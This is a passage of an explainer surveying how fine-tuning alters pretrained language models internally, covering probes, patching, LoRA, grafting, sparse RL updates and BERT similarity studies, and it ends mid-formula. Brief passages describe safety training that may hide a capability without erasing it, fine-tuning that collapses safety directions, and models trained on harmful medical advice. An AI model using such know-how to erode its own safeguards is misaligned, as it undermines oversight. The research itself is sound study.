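# How fine-tuning changes the inside of a pretrained neural network

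## Fine-tuning and the ways of looking inside a network

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned a general task. A developer takes a network that was trained for weeks to predict text and briefly trains it on something narrower, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. The resulting network behaves quite differently. The network before fine-tuning is called the base model.

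The effect of fine-tuning on a network's behaviour is easier to see than its effect on the network's internals. Fine-tuning might build new mechanisms, put existing ones to a new use, or leave them running and slightly modify their output. These changes can produce the same behaviour, and telling them apart is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

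In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues pretrained small language models to write children's stories with requested features, such as foreshadowing, a bad ending or a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop producing twists. If a fine-tuned model's stories no longer contain twists, reading them cannot show whether the model has lost the ability to write twists or still has it but doesn't use it.

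### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Fine-tuning changes the activations only by changing the weights, so a small change in one doesn't always mean a small change in the other.

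Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it computes an update and adds it on. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, where h is the stream as it enters the layer:

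h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it, so researchers can examine what a single component contributed. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head computes a "query" at one position and a "key" at every position it can draw on. It weights each position by how well its key matches the query, then copies a weighted mix of their information to the query's position. Near the end of a story, for example, a head might copy information from the first paragraph about a kindly neighbour.

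The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back down. Most researchers use "neurons" to mean the entries of that wide middle vector, although *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can refer to a single dimension of any activation. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP layer combines them into the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

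### Pretraining, imitation and reward

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and each error nudges the weights towards a better prediction. The size of the nudge depends on a setting called the learning rate. Most developers keep the details of pretraining private, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these models. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days to pretrain, mostly on 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Everything after pretraining took about nine days, including repeated trial runs.

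Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to imitate examples. The calculations are the same as in pretraining, but the text is now a set of prompts with good answers. For the story network, it would be stories without twists. Jain and colleagues define fine-tuning as training on a smaller dataset than in pretraining, with a learning rate that is often ten to a thousand times lower.

Reinforcement learning trains a network with scores instead of examples. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, divides the process between a generator, which produces attempts, and a trainer, which updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the version with "verifiable" rewards, the prompts have answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. For the story network, the reward could come from a classifier that gives a lower score to stories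 with a twist. The reward acts only on text that the network itself produces, so if every attempt at a prompt earns the same score, the scores give no basis for making one attempt more likely than another. The Olmo developers therefore removed prompts that the model already solved too often.

Many pipelines add a third step between these two, preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its updates to the weights are tiny. For the previous Olmo generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists preference-tuning learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The learning rate for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴, at least 300 times higher.

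Short training can still matter. After the first release, the Olmo team continued the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days, and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

The line between the base model and its fine-tuning is also less clear than the terms suggest. Late in pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, into which Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage alone raised the average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. Someone who compared only the finished base model with its fine-tuned version might credit fine-tuning with an ability the model had gained in midtraining.

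### What can happen to an ability

A capability is, loosely, a computation that the network can carry out and whose result one can read from its layers, whether or not the output uses it. Fine-tuning could increase the use of an existing capability, wrap it in other computation, erase it, or add a new one.

The story network could already write plain endings before fine-tuning, so training may simply have made it use that ability more, until it always writes plain endings. Training may instead have wrapped the ability to write twists, so that the network still computes the twist but a small change, probably near the output, turns it into something harmless. Or training may have removed the computation behind twists.

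The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning creates a wholly new ability. The ban on twists illustrates this poorly, because a network may not need a new ability to leave something out. A better example is a network that has never seen a twist and learns to write them. Jain and colleagues trained such a network as a control.

More than one of these outcomes can occur in the same network, and the differences have practical consequences. If the ability is intact under a wrapper, a little training on ordinary stories might bring the twists back, whereas the network would have to relearn an erased ability from scratch. This distinction matters more when developers use the same methods to stop language models from producing toxic or dangerous text.

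### Four instruments

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a property from a network's activations. To build one for twists, a researcher would record the activations at some layer for many stories, label each story as having a twist or not, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but no later layer may use it. A powerful probe can also work out the answer from incidental clues, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and report how far the real one beats it. Barez and colleagues warn that low accuracy proves little either, because the probe may be too simple to find the information. For the story network, a probe that succeeds after fine-tuning shows that the network still registers twists, but not that it could still write one.

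Activation patching tests whether a component of the network causes a behavior. The researcher runs the network on an opening that leads to a twist and saves its activations, then runs it on an opening that does not, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If a twist becomes more likely, that component carries something that helps cause twists. The researcher measures the effect as the difference in an output score with and without the replacement. Patching gives direct causal evidence about where something happens, but not how. A null result is weaker evidence because networks often have redundant routes, so another component may compensate.

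A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. One automated way to find circuits starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and discarding those whose effect falls below a threshold. Researchers then test what remains in two ways. Disabling it should damage the behaviour, and patching everything outside it with activations from an altered input should leave the behaviour intact. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, so a published circuit is better read as the main part of the mechanism than as all of it.

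Sparse autoencoders deal with a different problem, which is that single neurons are often unreadable: the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions in the space of activations. A direction that stands for an interpretable concept is a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. In the standard version it minimises

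‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one, zᵢ the strength of each dictionary entry and λ the price of using many entries. Researchers then label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most; one might respond whenever a character turns out to be someone else. The label is a hypothesis. It gains causal support only if strengthening or suppressing the direction changes what the network writes, and many entries fail that test.

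### Why a change needs its own explanation

All four instruments were built mainly to study one network at a time. An obvious way to study fine-tuning is to apply them to both the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare the results. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough and that the change itself should be explained.

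Their demonstration uses language models fine-tuned on bad medical advice that plays down symptoms and tells people to wait. In the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, they scored how much each word of a prompt contributed to the reply. In one prompt, the fine-tuned model's highest-scoring word was "headache". This is plausible, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning changed, since the base model may have relied on "headache" just as much. When they subtracted the base model's scores, "mild" had the largest increase, and this held across three repetitions of the fine-tuning.

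A sparse autoencoder trained on both models showed this more clearly. Of the 20 features that shifted most, eight had become weaker, and none of those eight were among the 20 most active features of the fine-tuned model. What fine-tuning suppresses is easy to miss when examining only the fine-tuned model, and suppression is what one would look for in the story network.

Subtracting the base model's internals from the fine-tuned model's does not isolate the effect of the training content, because any further training changes a network's internals somewhat. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore trained a placebo, using the same base model and procedure but correct medical advice. Across 93 prompts describing emergencies, the base model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Training on bad advice lowered that rate by between 9 and 29 percentage points (a 95% interval), while the placebo's rate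 did not change significantly. A similarity measure showed that most of the difference between the two models' activations was in the last three layers. Patching the base model's activations into the model trained on bad advice at the third-to-last layer raised its rate by 11.8 points, and the reverse patch lowered the base model's rate by 18.3 points. Patching an early layer had no significant effect, and neither did patching the placebo in the same way.

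This is decent evidence that something specific to the bad advice acts through that late layer, but the repair was partial and the method did not carry over smoothly to larger models. In three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the similarity measure selected the last layer, where patching is uninformative because it simply reproduces the other model's output. A modified measure selected a usable middle layer in one of them. In another, patching the layer it ranked first produced broken text. In the largest, it selected the last layer again, so the researchers used the third-to-last instead. Where a change appears to be located can therefore depend on the researchers' choice of measure and layer.

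The paper uses its argument to propose ten requirements, including a shared scale of measurement for both models, a control for ordinary training drift, a causal test, and a check on when during training the change appears. A critic could reply that researchers already compare models with existing tools, but the control, or placebo, is the hardest requirement to dismiss. For the story network, the placebo would be a copy of the base model trained for equally long on ordinary stories, including ones with twists. Without it, a researcher who finds a difference between the base model and the story network cannot tell whether the ban on twists caused it or whether any extra training would have.

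The same uncertainty applies to search, which is computation that generates candidate actions or outputs, evaluates them and selects among them. If a network contains a search mechanism directed at a goal, brief retraining might change the goal and leave the mechanism intact.

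## How small a change to the weights is enough

Fine-tuning changes a network only through its weights, so the most direct way to measure the change is to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. The difference usually looks small, but an update can be small by one measure and large by another. Training a handful of adjustable numbers can change every weight in a network, and an update that changes many weights may change each one only slightly. A small difference is therefore not enough to conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has.

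### Training a few hundred numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta measured how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), they left the full set of weights alone and trained a short list of d numbers, which a fixed random map spread over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights, θ_d is the short list and P is the random map. The list starts at zero, so training starts from the base model. Training can change every weight, but only along d independent directions. The researchers tried values of d from 10 to 10,000 and looked for the smallest that reached 90% of ordinary fine-tuning's score. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. That smallest d is their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension for that model.

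In two of the tasks, a model judges whether two sentences (MRPC, about 3,700 training examples) or two questions (QQP, about 363,000) mean the same thing. The models, BERT and RoBERTa, are early transformers that learned to fill in missing words.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

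Training 207 numbers was enough to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, on MRPC. Across a wider set of models, larger ones generally needed fewer numbers. The researchers also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling, even though pretraining never included those tasks.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the base model, so a low d mostly reflects the base model. The 90% threshold makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores 50%, so 76.5% (90% of 85%) is only about three quarters of the way from guessing to 85%. But a random map is a crude choice, and a better one might need fewer numbers.

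### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a widely used way of fine-tuning with a restricted update. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 weights in W. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so BA is zero at first. At this rank, BA's output depends on at most eight directions in the incoming vector and changes the outgoing vector along at most eight directions. BA can still change all 16.8 million entries of W. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts the count at about 2.5 million trained numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32.

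In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba. This raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%. To train so few numbers, they split each weight matrix into directions ordered by strength, kept the strongest two, and trained only a few numbers that remix them, sharing the same numbers across many matrices.

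The size of that gain is uncertain because elsewhere the same paper, citing another study, gives the model's score before fine-tuning as 88.2%. Harder tests are more informative. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2.

This result gives the strongest support for inferring that a model learned nothing new because its weights changed little. Instructions for solving word problems could not fit in 26 bytes, so nearly all of the method must already be in the base model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. The result varies by model family. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Meta's Llama models, possibly because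 Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers.

All of these experiments force the update to be small, so they show that a small update can be enough, but not what happens when the update is unconstrained.

### Grafting

Grafting starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and asks how much of its update one can throw away. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, copied a chosen subset of fine-tuned weights into the base model:

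θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ₀

The mask γ has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave at its pretrained value, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. To find the mask, the researchers started with the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection by gradient descent to keep the task error low. They did not retrain the copied weights.

RoBERTa-Base kept more than 95% of its fine-tuned accuracy when all but 0.01% of its weights, fewer than 8,500, were reset to their pretrained values. With the larger training sets, average accuracy on single-sentence tasks fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. On tasks that compare two sentences, the average fell from 84.3 to 80.9. These grafted models were also better calibrated than the fully fine-tuned ones, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, so some of the discarded changes had probably made the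 model overconfident.

How far a weight moved was a poor guide to its importance. When the researchers copied only the weights that had moved furthest, without adjusting the selection, the small grafts did much worse. The choice of positions therefore matters a great deal, and it also contains a lot of information. Recording which 8,500 of the 85 million weights were picked takes about 16 kilobytes, hundreds of times more than the 13-number update takes.

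Localisation also depends on how the model was trained. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a more elaborate update rule that is standard for large language models, small grafts worked well only when training included a penalty on the total movement of the weights. Some fine-tuned models may therefore not keep their new skill in a few thousand weights, though the technique has also worked well beyond text classification, including on the goals of a game-playing agent.

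### Sparse updates and rounding

Reinforcement learning seemed to produce sparse updates even when no mask or penalty enforced them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included preference tuning. It left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The changes were spread over nearly all layers and matrices.

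The researchers then repeated two training runs from the start, freezing every weight that had not changed in the original run. The new models scored as well as the originals or better, and more than 90% of their weights matched those of the originals. All the weights matched to within 10⁻⁴, but this is a lenient test because, at the learning rate used (5 × 10⁻⁷), a weight needs roughly 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far.

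Reinforcement learning itself may not be the reason so few weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Preference tuning on unfamiliar text changed more than 92% of the weights. The share that changes seems to depend on how closely the training text resembles what the model would already write.

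Rounding is a more basic problem with these counts. The published weights are in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step of reinforcement learning at their learning rate is about 0.000003. They found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% looked unchanged after rounding. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small steps add up until some cross the threshold. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also traces the sparsity in a 30-billion-parameter model to the conversion between number formats.

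Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this directly in *RL's Razor*. They ran the same training in 32-bit precision and got models that performed identically, with no sparsity.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that the sparsity is superficial but deny that precision alone explains it. They recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to bfloat16 and still found 36–92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. They also compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model steers updates towards particular regions.

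Rounding could also produce some of this overlap, because smaller weights need smaller changes to survive rounding, and all five runs began with the same small weights. Still, the two accounts are mostly compatible. Reinforcement learning moves weights less than supervised fine-tuning does, and rounding makes many of the tiny changes look like zero. But it isn't literally true that a small subnetwork learns while the rest of the model stays unchanged.

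Zhu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the strongest directions of each weight matrix. The 13-number method changes the weights only within those directions, yet it still gets much of the benefit. So changes may also work in directions that training tends to avoid.

Claims about rank also need care, because measured rank depends on how weak a direction must be before it is ignored. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, which seems at odds with LoRA's low-rank updates. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that a supervised update to a 360-million-parameter model had 95% of full rank with a cutoff at 1% of the strongest direction, but 46% with a cutoff at 10%. Random noise scored above 96% at both cutoffs. A nearly full-rank update may therefore consist of a few strong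 directions and many weak ones.

### Fine-tuning as a linear model

If the weights move only slightly, the network's output might change in a straight line with them. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea. For an input x, the approximation is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each weight. Two conditions have to hold: the straight line must describe the change in output well, and the gradients must stay about the same during training. Fine-tuning then behaves like regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, known as a kernel:

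K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

In the kernel regime, two inputs count as similar if the same change to the weights would move both outputs. The kernel, which measures this similarity, comes entirely from the base model, so training would add almost nothing new and would only decide how to combine features the base model supplies. This would also help explain why LoRA works, because random projections into a smaller space roughly preserve the dot products that make up the kernel.

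The experiments used RoBERTa-Base on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The kernel could solve 12 of the tasks about as well as fine-tuning, and eight consistently met both conditions. The first condition was fairly easy to meet, since the linear model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The approximation worked when a prompt made the task resemble pretraining, for example by adding "It was ___" to a film review and comparing the scores for "great" and "terrible". On some tasks, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with such a prompt but by as much as 16 without one. Consistent with this, Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a very wide network stays in the linear regime if the pretrained network can already nearly solve the task as posed.

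The linear approximation fails where the task fits pretraining badly. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was only a colon, and with 16 examples per class the kernel reached 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel reached 65.5% with 64 examples and fine-tuning reached 77.3%. For sorting news by topic, fine-tuning with Adam, the update rule on which AdamW builds, did not follow the linear approximation, even though the kernel did well enough to show that a linear change would have been sufficient.

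These results come from small classification tasks on one early model, so they are weak evidence for a linear account of long reinforcement learning runs on a model that writes thousands of tokens per answer.

### Experts near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dispensed with training steps altogether. They added random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and checked whether it got better at a task. Their measure, solution density, is the probability that a random nudge ε improves the score s by at least m:

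δ(m) = P[s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m]

The noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of 0.001. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density of improved copies rose steadily with model size. These copies were mostly specialists. Across 500 random nudges and seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, a nudge that helped with one task often hurt another. This specialisation also grew with model size.

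Gan and Isola turned the observation into a training method called RandOpt. It tests thousands of noisy copies on a small training set, keeps the best (usually 50) and chooses each answer by a vote among them. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 58.8% to 76.4% and a 3-billion-parameter one from 79.8% to 87.1%. With 2,000 copies of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the method reached 70% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, after 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors. RandOpt matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most comparisons with equal training computation. It did not help the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 and achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining.

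Voting accounts for part of this success. A single noisy copy did much worse than 50 together, and on Countdown the ordinary methods reached about 79% when they also used voting over many answers. But Gan and Isola distilled the 50 copies into one model by training it on their answers, and it kept most of the gain on GSM8K, so the improvement does not depend entirely on voting when the model is used.

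Formatting accounts for another part of the gain. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% accuracy under a strict answer checker. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems that the base model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Standard reinforcement learning also gained a good deal from formatting. Random noise contains no information about mathematics, so a successful copy's abilities must come from the pretrained weights and the selection. This is good evidence that small changes to a large model's weights can produce many useful behaviours, at least on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about harder skills. The gains levelled off as the number of copies grew, and Gan and Isola leave open whether the method could produce dramatically new skills.

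What counts as "close" also depends on the scale of comparison. A typical nudge of 0.001 is more than 300 times the size of a single reinforcement learning step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Such a nudge moves every weight substantially, yet large models mostly keep working afterwards.

### From "small change" to "nothing new"

Distance in weight space is a poor measure of how much a network's behavior has changed. Reordering the neurons in an MLP layer changes nearly every weight in that layer but none of the outputs. Conversely, setting one well-placed scaling factor to zero can shut down everything that depends on it.

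Experiments also show that the size of a weight change is only loosely related to its effect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In a small image classifier, some large weight changes caused no forgetting while some small ones did, and measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%.

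The effect of a small change to the weights depends on its direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) considers safety training that depends on a small set of directions in weight space. Fine-tuning on unrelated material systematically disturbs these directions more than random changes would, because training follows gradients, which can lead straight into the sensitive directions even when the step is short. Random changes would almost never disturb them much, because weight space has billions of dimensions.

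A weight update holds some information about the training that produced it. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes an audit that uses only model weights. It compares an unknown update with reference updates from models trained to comply with harmful requests and from models trained on other material. The auditor needs the base model and the reference updates, and can learn what kind of training took place but not which mechanism it altered.

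A 26-byte change is too small to hold a large body of new knowledge or a long procedure. It could lead the model to use an old skill in a new setting, or to combine two old skills that the base model never used together. Whether such a combination counts as a new ability depends on what the model can then solve, and counting the changed weights can't settle that for reinforcement learning or any other kind of training.

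The number of changed weights also doesn't show whether the story network can still devise plot twists. Changing a few weights near the output could leave that ability intact but hide it, while changing equally few in an early layer could disable it.

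## What probes and similarity measures show about each layer

Researchers also compare a network's activations before and after fine-tuning, one layer at a time, because counting changed weights does not show which computations changed. Probes test a layer's activations for one chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, while similarity measures compare the layer's activations as a whole.

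Much of the early work used BERT, usually the version with 12 layers and 110 million weights. BERT is tiny by today's standards and doesn't generate running text, so the findings may not hold for current chat models. They are still a useful starting point because researchers have since made similar measurements on larger models.

### What BERT kept

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question within a passage (SQuAD), and linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically (dependency parsing). They then froze each model and trained probes, which are small neural networks, to predict eight linguistic properties from its activations. They did the same with the original BERT and with a version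 whose weights were random. The table gives F1 scores for four of the properties. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a probe misses correct labels or gives wrong ones.

| Property | Untrained | Base BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 83.9 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| Phrase type | 71.5 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 88.7 |
| Semantic role | 77.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
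| Relation between two things | 39.0 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 |

No probe score fell by as much as 3 points, and repeating the same fine-tuning changed scores by about 0.7 points. Training on parsing raised the score on the phrase-type probe by more than 4 points, which makes sense because both concern sentence structure. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not cause catastrophic forgetting, the wholesale loss of earlier learning.

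The losses look larger when compared with the untrained network's scores. That network scored 83.9 on parts of speech, presumably because even random vectors differ from word to word. For semantic roles (who did what to whom), pretraining raised the score by about 15 points to 92.9, and fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered it to 90.0. Most of the information survived, but the 2.9-point drop is almost a fifth of what pretraining had added.

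Another weakness of trained probes is that a probe may happen to train better on one model than on the other. In *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided this with a probe that needs no training. They fine-tuned BERT to answer real search queries from Wikipedia pages, which raised its F1 score on short answers from under 5 to 43. Then they checked whether matching expressions, such as a song title and the "it" that refers to the song, had more similar vectors than mismatched ones.

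The first five layers performed almost identically before and after fine-tuning. Synonyms and abbreviations matched equally well at every layer. Fine-tuning improved only the skills that the task depends on, such as resolving pronouns and finding where an answer begins and ends, and only after the fifth layer.

### Measuring similarity between layers

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares how two models arrange the same inputs. The researcher runs both models on these inputs and, within each model, measures how similar the vectors are for every pair of inputs, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. The score is the correlation between the two models' lists of similarities.

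Suppose the inputs are three short reviews: (A) "The film was great", (B) "The film was dreadful" and (C) "The soup was great". A base model might group them by topic, while a model trained to judge sentiment might group them by opinion. With invented numbers:

| Pair | Base model | Lightly tuned | Heavily tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
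| Correlation with base | 1 | 0.99 | −0.29 |

Each list averages 0.4. Subtracting this average leaves 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3 for the base model and 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 for the lightly tuned one, so their correlation is

(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3) / √(0.38 × 0.26) ≈ 0.99

The heavily tuned model's score is negative because tuning changed which reviews have similar vectors. The score depends only on the similarities within each model, so it would be exactly 1 if the two models' vectors differed only by a rotation.

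Merchant and colleagues applied this method to 5,000 tokens at each layer of BERT. With Wikipedia sentences as input, nearly all the change was in the top layers. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity score of 0.84 with the base model. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to diverge by layer 4 or 5. The top layers may change most partly because training signals reach them first and weaken as they travel back toward the input.

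A change in similarity might have no effect on the task, so the researchers also froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the rest. On MNLI, performance hardly dropped as long as the last two layers could change. On SQuAD, it dropped clearly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing needed more free layers than either. This supports the similarity scores, because the tasks that changed layers further from the output also needed those changes to perform well.

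The method also showed that fine-tuning on MNLI changed BERT's representations of MNLI sentences far more than those of Wikipedia sentences, and the same was true of fine-tuning on SQuAD. Both models' representations of text unlike their fine-tuning data stayed close to the base model's.

### XLNet and the geometry of labels

BERT's pattern does not hold for every model of its generation. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT and two related models on MNLI: ELECTRA, which learns in pretraining to spot words that another network has replaced, and XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled order. The similarity scores fell mainly in the top layers of BERT and ELECTRA, while XLNet changed drastically.

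They also used a probe that takes into account how hard the information is to extract. It treats the labels as a message to transmit and computes

compression = bits needed without the representations / bits needed with them

A score of 1 means the representations don't help at all. For grammatical dependencies, fine-tuning lowered the score at XLNet's last layer from 7.3 to 3.1, compared with a drop from 11.1 to 9.8 for BERT and from 13.6 to 12.0 for ELECTRA. But at XLNet's best layer, the sixth, the score fell only from 14.1 to 13.5. So even a model whose representations changed drastically kept most of the grammatical information that a probe can read from its middle layers. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that XLNet's upper layers changed more easily because they held less linguistic information before fine-tuning.

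They also found a flaw in an earlier method for locating information, which trains a probe on a weighted mix of all the layers and treats the layer with the largest weight as the most informative. XLNet's input layer has much shorter vectors than the other layers, so the probe gives it a large weight just to compensate for the difference in length.

Similarity scores show how much the arrangement of a layer's vectors changed, but not in what way. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), Zhou and Srikumar grouped the vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each made up of vectors with the same label. The fewer clusters this takes, the simpler the arrangement. In the smallest BERT, with 4.4 million weights, separating the parts of speech took 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards.

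Before fine-tuning, a linear boundary could already separate the labels in four of the five tasks tested on the standard BERT, so training only a classifier on top could have been enough. Fine-tuning still pushed the clusters of same-label examples apart, in different directions and by different amounts. It preserved their overall layout, though, and even in the upper layers, the distances between clusters before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5.

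Fine-tuning can also weaken distinctions that the new task doesn't need. Zhou and Srikumar probed for the function of prepositions, such as marking a place or a time. Probing the base model's representations gave 87.8% accuracy. Fine-tuning on a closely related preposition task moved most of the clusters for these functions farther apart and raised accuracy to 88.5%. Fine-tuning on parts of speech, where every preposition gets the same label, moved all 40 clusters closer together and lowered accuracy to 83.2%, even with a new probe.

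### Why features for unfamiliar inputs stay put

A simple theory fits the finding that representations of unfamiliar text move less. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a network with two linear layers:

f(x) = v · Bx

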